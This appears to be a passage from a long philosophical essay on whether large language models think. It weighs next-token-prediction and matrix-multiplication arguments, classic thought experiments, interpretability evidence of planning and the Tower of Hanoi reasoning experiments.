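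In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies that he meant chatbots are *just* next-token predictors and so can't have beliefs, as many readers had thought. He regrets writing that tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction and would now say "cast as". He asks when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it fits best where a creature finds something out and changes what it says or does. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. He thinks the word becomes more appropriate as engineers add images, web searches, the ability to run code and finally a robot body.

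Someone with locked-in syndrome can't walk over to a pot to look inside, but he can change his mind about what it holds if a nurse tilts it towards him. So having beliefs presumably requires being able to correct them in response to evidence, but not being able to gather that evidence oneself. An AI agent that reports a file as saved, opens the folder, finds nothing there and corrects its report does something similar, though in a much smaller world. By Shanahan's standard, the word "belief" fits this agent better than it fitted a simple chatbot in 2022, even though the model inside still returns probabilities for the next token.

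### From "predicts" to "only predicts"

The usual argument is that a language model predicts the next token, so that is all it does. Cappelen and Dever call this the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

A sceptic could add the premise that next-token prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever answer with a dilemma. If "everything it does" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands. If it doesn't, she has assumed what she set out to prove. The dilemma overlooks that she can describe what needs explaining in neutral terms. Anna and Ben agree that the chatbot printed a plan that kept the cousins apart, and Ben can try to explain this without mentioning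 understanding. But he still has to give that explanation, and "it predicted the tokens" doesn't explain why those tokens were probable.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a "Redescription Fallacy", in which a critic describes a system in simple, non-mental terms and concludes from this that it lacks some mental capacity. The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings, or that brains can't think because they are only neurons firing. The argument becomes valid if the critic shows that nothing fitting the description could have the capacity. For example, a piano with no moving parts could not play a chord. Nobody has shown that predicting the next token rules out reasoning in this way.

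According to Grzankowski and colleagues, a debunking explanation succeeds only if it is better than the mental explanation and competes with it, so that accepting one means rejecting the other.

An explanation at one level often doesn't rule out an explanation at another. Your neurons explain why you reached for an umbrella, and so does your belief that it will rain. Some philosophers think the neural explanation does rule out the mental one, but if so, people's beliefs don't explain their actions either. A deflationist who rejects that conclusion has to say why the lower-level explanation rules out the mental one in a machine but not in a person. Similarly, explaining a model's output by its training to predict the next token often doesn't rule out explaining it by reasoning. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a small logic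 problem, and a model might learn to predict the next word by solving the logic problem.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that explaining an output by next-token prediction sometimes does compete with explaining it by a mental state. Human writing is full of sentences such as "I feel lonely", so a model trained on it would produce them whether or not it felt anything. A chatbot's report of loneliness is therefore poor evidence that it is lonely. A correct answer to a new puzzle is different, because copying how people write about puzzles usually isn't enough to solve one.

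Where the explanations do compete, simplicity decides between them only if they are otherwise equally good. The deflationist can say that hers is simpler because it does without mental states, but it also gives us less idea of what to expect. Suppose a model reads a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. The model correctly predicts that Sally will look in the basket. If it can represent what people believe, we should expect it to do well on other stories about mistaken beliefs. Saying that it predicts the next token gives us no such expectation, because that is true whether it succeeds or fails. Similarly, the chatbot was predicting tokens both when it put the cousins side by side and when it separated them.

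### Whether people are predictors too

The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) and argues that people are predictors at the same level of description as language models. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next and changes its connections when it is wrong. A child learns addition partly because knowing how to add lets her predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But as an adult, she does sums without thinking about predictions.

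Alexander separates the process that shaped a mind from what the mind does. Evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, but a mathematician working on a proof isn't thinking about reproduction. A monk can even use his evolved brain to choose celibacy. Similarly, he says, training a model to predict text shaped it, but what it learned needn't look like a calculation of which word usually comes next.

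The comparison with the brain is looser than this suggests. Alexander calls it close but not exact. Predictive coding is influential, but neuroscientists still dispute how much of the brain's learning it explains. A child can also act on her predictions, for example by pushing a cup off the table to see what happens, while a model's predictions during pretraining don't affect the text it is given. She can see and touch the cup, but the model is mostly trained on what people have chosen to write about cups. A model's output also comes directly from its predictions, while people don't normally make the sounds they predict.

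These differences may affect what each system can learn. Training by reward narrows one of them, because the model's own replies then determine what it learns from. But Alexander's main point doesn't depend on an exact parallel. Even if predictive coding turned out to be false, evolution would still show that a process can select for one thing and produce a system that does another. Evolution can't show that prediction has produced thought in language models, though, since it also produced organisms, such as oysters, that reproduce successfully without doing mathematics.

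### Evidence of planning

Researchers can partly check what happens inside a model. In 2025, a team at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought and found a rhyme only near the end of the line.

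The researchers looked for "features", patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted features for an unrelated word, such as "green", the model often wrote a sensible line that led up to that word. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. So the planned word affected the words before it.

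A smaller example comes from a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a discussion of this research. The commenter, who appears to be a member of the team, says that when Claude is asked what to call someone who studies the stars, it selects "astronomer" before it outputs "An". This is weaker evidence than the couplets because, according to the commenter, the team left it out of the paper.

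Results for other models are mixed. *What's the Plan?* used simpler methods on many models and found that researchers could change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, by altering the model's internal state. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. They then copied internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changed, and found that only the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, relied on the information at the line break.

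A state counts as a representation only if the system uses the information in it, and Ma and Rui found no sign of such use in most of these models. Altering a model's state can also make it do something it wouldn't normally do. There is good evidence that some models sometimes plan a rhyme, but it doesn't show that language models in general plan.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), also from Anthropic, presents a more general method. For each layer of the network, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in the layer's internal state would affect the words the model might produce, both immediately and later, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. Applying the average to a particular state gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say at some point, even if the model never says them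 in that conversation.

Many of these words were neither in the input nor about to appear in the output. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five, but inside the model they found "halfway" and "done" as it counted, along with words such as "thoughts". The list switched to the next token only in the last few layers. When the researchers suppressed this set of internal representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

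This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing happens inside except a choice of the next word. A defender of that claim could cite the fact that the method describes every internal state by the words it might lead to, but those include words the model might say much later or never. The evidence is limited because the method finds only concepts that match a single token, unless researchers extend it, and Gurnee and colleagues call it an approximate tool. The research also comes from the company that makes the model.

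Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a "global workspace", a store of information that many processes in the brain can use, but they take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) take up that question in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Under functional accounts of thinking, a state that represents "rabbit" and guides the words leading up to it is a small piece of planning, whether or not the model experiences anything.

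Predicting the next token can involve more than word statistics. Alexander describes a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To make this prediction, the model tracks how many characters the line already has and compares that number with the expected length, using positions on a curve in a six-dimensional space.

### Marks that the prediction objective leaves

The training objective explains some of what models do. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant to the solution. One of their tests was a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The same steps decode any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only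 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

The same team later tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained by reward to reason before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of familiar tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its score on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. This makes sense if training by reward adjusts a model's earlier predictions without erasing them. Both models are old, so these scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. The pattern could also be hidden in a model that gets nearly every message right.

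These results count against one claim made by Grzankowski and colleagues, that explanations based on a model's training apply only in hindsight and don't predict where the model will fail. McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to predict a pattern of errors, which they then found.

The models may still have been reasoning when they decoded the messages. People also do better with familiar material, as when Wason's card puzzle is recast as one about beer, and someone decoding a message by hand will notice a slip more easily if the result should be ordinary English. The effect of probability is evidence about how a system reaches its answers and when to distrust them, but it can appear both in a system that reasons imperfectly and in one that only matches patterns.

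Ben could use this in the argument about the wedding. Most published seating plans keep enemies apart, so he should expect the chatbot to make more mistakes if the couple want every guest to sit next to someone they dislike. If it makes more mistakes, its training helps explain why. If its plan works anyway, "it predicted the next token" will still be true, but Ben will need another explanation for how it found the plan.

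## The claim that a language model only multiplies matrices

Some people who deny that chatbots think point to how the models compute instead of how they were trained. They say a language model only multiplies matrices. Concluding directly from this that it can't think would repeat the redescription fallacy, but several older arguments, some of them stronger than the slogan, could supply the missing step.

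### What the slogan leaves out

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix gives a new list whose entries are weighted sums of the old entries. For example, if the list is (5, 1) and a row of the matrix is (2, 3), that row gives the entry 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13. Sums like this make up most of the arithmetic in a language model, so the claim that it only multiplies matrices is nearly true.

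As Millière and Buckner explain, each artificial neuron also applies an "activation function" to its weighted sum before passing the result on. A simple one replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, which mathematicians write as max(0, s). If the model only multiplied matrices, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because multiplying by one matrix and then by another has the same effect as multiplying by a single third matrix.

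A tiny network shows the difference this makes. Let x be 1 if the first of the quarrelling cousins sits at table one and 0 if he sits at table two, and let y be the same for the second cousin. The cousins sit at different tables when exactly one of x and y is 1. No weighted sum plus a constant, ax + by + c, can give 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise. The outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, as do the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the first pair should add up to 0 and the second to 2.

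Two neurons with the activation function are enough:

h1 = max(0, x + y)

h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

| x | y | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

h1 is the number of cousins at table one, and h2 is 1 only if both are there. Without the two max steps, the output would be (x + y) − 2(x + y − 1) = 2 − x − y, which wrongly gives 2 when both cousins are at table two.

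The steps that the slogan leaves out affect what a network can compute. This does not show that the network thinks, because a staircase light with a switch at each end can follow the same rule.

Attention also does more than multiply by fixed matrices, because it calculates some of its multipliers from the text. Suppose a model has read "The student chose the class because it". To update the numbers for "it", the network calculates each token's relevance score from the current numbers for that token and for "it". It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the shares add up to 1. If only "class" and "student" counted and their scores were 2 and 0, the share for "class" would be e² ÷ (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and the share for "student" would be about 0.12. The network mixes in information from each token according to its share. In another sentence,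 the same trained weights could give "student" the larger share.

Critics are right that a language model only does arithmetic, but equations can also describe neurons. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described simplified neurons that fire when the weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold, and the artificial neurons in language models descend from these. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. If nothing that follows equations can think, it seems that people can't think either.

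### Leibniz's mill and the patient clerk

In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged so that a visitor could walk inside it, as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that would explain a perception. Applied to a language model, the argument is that because no single multiplication thinks, a trillion of them together don't think either.

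That inference from the parts to the whole fails. The seating network works out from x and y whether the cousins are apart, although none of its three steps does so alone. A visitor to an enlarged brain would likewise find cells exchanging ions and chemicals, but no single cell that understood anything about weddings. Leibniz accepted that his argument also applied to brains. He regarded living bodies as machines and thought that perception belongs to a simple substance without parts. His argument is therefore consistent with belief in an immaterial mind, but not with the belief that brains think.

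A defender could object that the seating network is a bad comparison, because we can see exactly how its parts produce the answer, but nobody can see how parts of any kind produce an experience. This is a serious puzzle about consciousness, in brains as much as in chips. Thinking in the functional sense is less puzzling, because researchers can sometimes trace how a model's parts lead to a result, as they did with the planned rhyme.

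Another argument relies on the fact that a person could do all of a model's arithmetic with pencil and paper. A model that uses all of its trillion weights needs about two trillion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. A clerk who did one operation every second without a break would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single token. Given enough time, he could write out the whole seating plan without knowing that it had anything to do with a wedding. It seems absurd to say that anything in his office was thinking about the wedding, and since the chip does the same arithmetic, the argument concludes that it isn't thinking either.

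The clerk is in much the same position as Searle in the Chinese Room, so a defender of machine thought can again say that the clerk is only part of the system. Also, even if doing the calculation on paper involves no thinking, running it on a chip might. Astronomers can calculate the Moon's path on paper, and the Moon still moves. If the equations for neurons were good enough, the clerk could calculate what happens in a bride's brain while she plans her seating, and she would still have planned it. Anyone making the argument therefore needs a reason to think that the chip is more like the paper than like the bride's brain.

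The clerk creates a difficulty for functional definitions of thinking, since they may imply that he and his paper together are thinking very slowly. Some people will reject the definitions for this reason, but the extreme slowness may be part of why the implication seems odd. The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that only the order of the steps matters in a digital computation. A million years between two steps wouldn't change the computation, whereas a brain works in continuous physical time. Seth is writing about consciousness, and long gaps don't obviously prevent reasoning. A mathematician can leave a proof half finished for ten years and then complete it. It is harder to judge whether reasoning is possible with a long gap between every two steps.

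### Whether simulated thought is thought

Searle offered a reason to treat calculations on a chip like calculations on paper. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, so he saw no reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, develops this idea in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He notes that a graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis without making any glucose. Similarly, a mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones that a living heart does. He concludes that running a program can simulate consciousness but can't produce it.

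This conclusion is about consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends Lerchner, stresses that his main target is the claim that AI systems can be conscious. But Lerchner also says in passing that thinking combines concepts the thinker has drawn from experience. An unconscious machine then could not think, but only because he has already made experience a condition of having concepts.

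Fire and photosynthesis are also poor comparisons if thinking is more like arithmetic. Seth himself says that a simulation doesn't produce the thing it simulates unless that thing is a computation. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, an online discussion of his views, contrasts a simulated hurricane, which makes nobody wet, with a simulated calculator, which really adds. Similarly, nobody can eat the glucose from a simulated leaf, but the couple can use a seating plan for eight guests that a simulated planner finds.

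A defender of Searle may say that the couple have a real plan but that no real planning produced it. *Computation enables action* (2026), a reply to Lerchner on an internet forum, holds that processing concepts is the same thing as thinking, whether neurons or electronics do it, and that inner experience is a separate question. This follows from a functional definition of thinking, but it answers the objection too quickly, because it won't persuade anyone who rejects that definition.

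*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) concedes that a device which copies only outward behaviour may lack the internal mechanism that matters for consciousness. But it argues that a machine with the right causal organisation would not be a mere imitation, and that calling a machine a "simulation" doesn't tell us whether it has that organisation. The same holds for thinking. Block's table imitates a thinker's conversation without a suitable mechanism, but other machines that produce the same conversation might have one.

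Equations for neurons don't refute Searle or Lerchner, who can reply that a brain is like a storm and a program is like a weather forecast. But a language model in use is also physical, because it runs on chips in which currents switch on and off. Equations can describe those currents, just as Hodgkin and Huxley's equations describe the currents in a squid's axon, but in both cases the equations are distinct from the physical thing. The model's engineers also didn't build it to simulate a brain cell by cell. If thinking is functional, whether the model thinks depends on how its physical states are organised and what they do.

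### Whether thinking needs living tissue

Critics may say that the organisation isn't enough because thinking needs a living brain. Grzankowski and colleagues give an example of an argument with this structure, in which a language model can't feel pain because it produces its output by matrix multiplication, a disembodied process, and only a system with a body can feel pain. The conclusion depends mainly on the premise about bodies, and matrix multiplication matters only because it is supposed to show that the model has no body.

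Seth makes the most developed case for a premise of this kind, though his is about life and consciousness. He thinks life is probably necessary for consciousness, but admits that no one has a conclusive argument for this. In his view, the brain's main function is to keep the body alive, partly by predicting and regulating variables such as heart rate and blood oxygen. He suggests that emotions and moods arise from these predictions, and that the processes behind them extend to the metabolism of each cell.

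Seth also thinks that McCulloch and Pitts's neurons leave out too much. He cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products from their metabolism. A silicon part that perfectly replaced such a neuron would need a metabolism too. Seth can therefore accept that scientists have equations for neurons but deny that they capture everything that matters. Even a complete set of equations would describe metabolism without carrying it out.

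The comparison with neurons therefore doesn't refute his argument, but the argument doesn't show that a chatbot can't think. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness and counts reasoning and goal-directed planning as aspects of intelligence. He also allows that some aspects of mind could be computational even if consciousness isn't. To conclude from Seth's view that a chatbot doesn't think, Ben would have to add that all thinking is conscious. But a mathematician can go to bed stuck on a proof and wake up with it, which suggests that some thinking is unconscious.

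One could instead argue that thinking needs life. Every undisputed thinker is alive, but until people built calculating machines, everything that did sums was alive too. A better argument would identify something that living tissue contributes to working out a seating plan. Clearing waste keeps the bride's neurons healthy enough for her to plan, but a chip needs cooling in much the same way. Kleiner also argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, an engineer could perhaps build a machine that had them.

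### Putnam's rock

Functional definitions also risk being too broad. If thinking is carrying out the right computation, something has to determine which computations a physical object carries out. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system carries out every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Shagrir explains in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that this implies a human and a rock have the same functional organisation. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

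Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock lying in the sun changes slightly from minute to minute, so call its exact physical conditions over four minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4. Define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4". Under this definition, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. The same method works for a list of any length, including the states a chip goes through while a chatbot plans a wedding. If going through those states is thinking, then the rock is thinking too.

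Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened, whereas a system that carries out a computation must also be one that would have gone through the right states if it had started in a different state or received a different input. Suppose someone maps the rock at noon onto x = 1 and y = 0 in the seating network, and the rock a minute later onto the output 1. If both cousins had been at table one, the network would have given 0. One can test this on a chip by changing the input, but the mapping identifies nothing in the rock that one could change to move the second cousin, and it gives no reason why the rock would then have been in a state that means 0.

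Chalmers recognised that this condition is still too loose, because some very simple systems can meet it when the automaton takes no input. One example is a system with a clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. He therefore also required each component of the computation's state to match a separate part of the physical system, and those parts to affect one another as the rules require, for every combination of values. In a chip that runs the seating network, one group of voltages would hold h1 and another h2, and changing either would change the output as the network's rules require. Very few objects meet this condition for any given complicated computation.

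The online essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* notes that, by Putnam's method, a list of whole numbers also carries out any program, with each number N standing for step N. Such a mapping only lists the computation's steps, so somebody has to work them out first. A person who wanted a seating plan from the rock would have to find the plan before she could write the key for reading it.

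Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim: over a limited period, any open physical system goes through the states that a program goes through on one particular input. Bishop thinks this is enough to challenge computational theories of consciousness, because what a machine experiences now shouldn't depend on what it would have done with an input it never received. He may be right about experience, but whether a system worked out an answer does depend on what it would have done with other inputs. A stopped clock shows the right time twice a day, but it isn't keeping time, because it would have shown the same hour whatever the time was.

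Lerchner uses an idea similar to Putnam's. He imagines a device that steps through a sequence of voltages. The voltages could be a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of stock prices, depending on the key someone uses to read them. Lerchner concludes that computation requires a "mapmaker", a conscious being who decides which voltages count as which symbols, so computation can't produce consciousness in the first place.

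Chalmers's conditions distinguish a chip from a rock, because the chip's states would lead to one another in the required pattern whatever anyone called them, but they don't settle whether the chip's voltages stand for notes or prices. If the theories that explain representation by use and function are right, though, a state can stand for something without a conscious being assigning its meaning. In the seating network, x stands for a cousin only because someone stipulated it. There is a stronger case that a pattern a language model uses to plan a rhyme on "rabbit" means something to the system itself.

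### What one pass can compute

The mathematics does establish some limits. Millière and Buckner note that researchers can use complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to prove bounds on what transformers, the networks behind most language models, can compute. A transformer passes its input through the same fixed number of layers each time it is run to get the next token.

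In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a circuit of fixed depth can compute anything that a transformer calculating with a limited number of digits computes in one pass. The circuit's gates resemble McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. A circuit for a longer input can have more gates side by side, but not more steps in sequence. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that such circuits can't solve certain problems in which each step depends on the one before.

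One such problem is a version of the shell game. A ball is under one of five cups, a text lists which two cups change places at each move, and the network must say where the ball ends up. Following the moves in order takes one step per move. A network can save steps by combining each pair of neighbouring moves into a single rearrangement, then combining those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. That takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 moves and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers stays the same. So if the theorists are right, every such network has some list length beyond which it can't reliably find the ball in one pass.

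Writing intermediate steps changes this. If the model writes down the ball's position after each move, it gets at least one new pass per position, and each pass only has to read the last position and apply the next move. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that slightly idealised transformers can solve every yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, if they can write a number of steps proportional to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, they can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in time that also grows as a fixed power of the length.

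These theorems are about what a network could do with suitable weights, which training may not find. A model can also write steps that have no effect on its answer. But the theorems explain why the text between a question and an answer can help a model compute the answer. When the chatbot wrote its faulty seating plan, the line about the mistake and the second plan, it made another pass through its layers for each token, using all the earlier tokens as input.

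People have a similar limit. Hardly anyone can multiply two four-digit numbers at a glance, but many can do it on paper, so failing without written steps doesn't show that a system can't think. The limit doesn't come from matrix multiplication, because a model that fails the shell game in one pass and succeeds when it writes down the positions uses the same matrices both times.

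## The Tower of Hanoi experiment: failure as evidence against thinking

Writing out steps frees a model from the limits of a single pass. If it writes thousands of words and still fails at a simple puzzle, those limits no longer explain the failure, which may look like evidence that the model wasn't thinking. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported many such failures from experiments at Apple. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presents them as further evidence that even "reasoning models" can't reason reliably about problems unlike their training data.

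### The puzzles and the results

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. She can't move the largest disk to the third peg until all the smaller ones are on the middle peg. So she has to solve the puzzle for the smaller disks, move the largest disk once, and then solve the smaller puzzle again to put the rest on top. If M(n) is the minimum number of moves for n disks, then M(1) = 1 and

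M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1.

The puzzle takes at least 7 moves with 3 disks, 1,023 with 10 and 1,048,575 with 20. Researchers can therefore make the solution much longer by adding disks, without changing the rules.

Shojaee and colleagues also used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must swap sides by sliding or jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding checkers, actor-agent pairs or blocks.

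"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It compared the last two with versions that don't write such a chain. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, usually with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

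On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds of model had an accuracy of about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower nearly every time when it reasoned first, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

The models also wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, though most were well below their length limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini. In another test, the researchers put a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. The models still failed at almost the same point.

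### Which criticisms held up

Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply whose writing is credited mostly to the model Claude Opus, that some of the river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can never cross in a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues had counted every such case as a failure by the model. They dropped those cases in a revised version of their paper, but noted that the models had mostly failed from three pairs upwards, even though three pairs need only 11 crossings.

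Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used only river puzzles that have a solution. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, and it solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. Nobody is ever without their own agent, and the 99 trips over and 98 trips back follow the same pattern. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. So the early failures on river puzzles seem to reflect the models that Apple tested, and the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

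Lawsen also argued that the models' answers were too long for the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers with more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggested that the models stopped early to avoid long answers, and cited one model's output that gave this reason. But stopping early can't explain an illegal move, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks.

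Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Most of the programs were correct, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who uses software to solve an integral hasn't shown that she understands integration. This is a fair reply, but it also weakens their own test, because putting the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt adds nothing new if a model has already learned it.

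They answered this objection by pointing to Checker Jumping, a puzzle with a less familiar solution, where supplying a method didn't help either. But this method tells the model to try each possible move and go back when it gets stuck. The model still has to do all the searching, so it isn't surprising that the method didn't help much. The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence that the models had trouble carrying out a known procedure accurately.

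### How small errors produce a collapse

A small, steady error rate per move would produce a sudden fall in accuracy as disks are added, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution with n disks is p^(2^n − 1). A sudden fall may therefore suggest that the model stops reasoning at a certain size, but it doesn't establish this.

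| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if 99% of moves are right | Perfect solutions if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost none | 2% |

Shojaee and colleagues also considered whether the software's random choice of tokens causes the errors. They ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always produced the most probable token, and it still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but small errors in the probabilities could still make the wrong token the most probable one.

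The table's assumption is too simple, though. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, which a constant error rate wouldn't lead us to expect. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit their data badly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long task until a wrong token wins. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. In the simplest case, where q is 2, the formula reduces to

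accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The model does the same thing throughout, but its accuracy stays high for a while and then drops quickly. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three models and eight tasks with 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, though it failed completely on one task.

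If small errors are the problem, catching them should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought, to solve the tower with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Each run of the model received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It produced one move and the resulting position, which was passed to the next run. The surrounding software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each step until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

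Suppose the model gets one move in a thousand wrong and its errors are independent. Without voting, it would have practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the chance of a perfect solution is about 99.9%. This shows that a model can carry out a simple rule reliably when something keeps its errors from accumulating. It doesn't show that the model could have planned the solution, because the researchers supplied the strategy.

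Several of Apple's findings therefore hold. The models failed at towers well within their output limits, and they wrote less near the point of failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar drop in Gemini's reasoning when they asked for a few moves at a time, which the accumulation of errors doesn't obviously explain. But these findings don't establish that the models' reasoning "collapses", because a model that reasons in the same way at every size could produce the same curve.

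Newer models still show sharp drops. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, among them Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on easy versions and often fell by more than 50% past some level of difficulty. They had predicted that accuracy would decline gradually if models were really reasoning and abruptly if they were matching patterns. But they also give the formula behind the table above, which implies an abrupt fall for the Tower of Hanoi even if every move is equally reliable. Stronger models have come out since, so these thresholds are probably out of date. Raju and Netrapalli also note that models can easily write a program to solve puzzles like these.

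### From failure to the absence of a capacity

Grzankowski and colleagues set out the general argument from failure, which they call the robustness strategy, in three steps:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should do well on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at some task of this kind.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

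They compare this to a tutor whose student does well on her arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor will start to wonder whether the student has cheated or memorised the answers. This reasoning is sensible, but it shows only that the tutor should be less confident in the student's ability. She should change her mind again if she learns that the other tests were in a language the student can't read.

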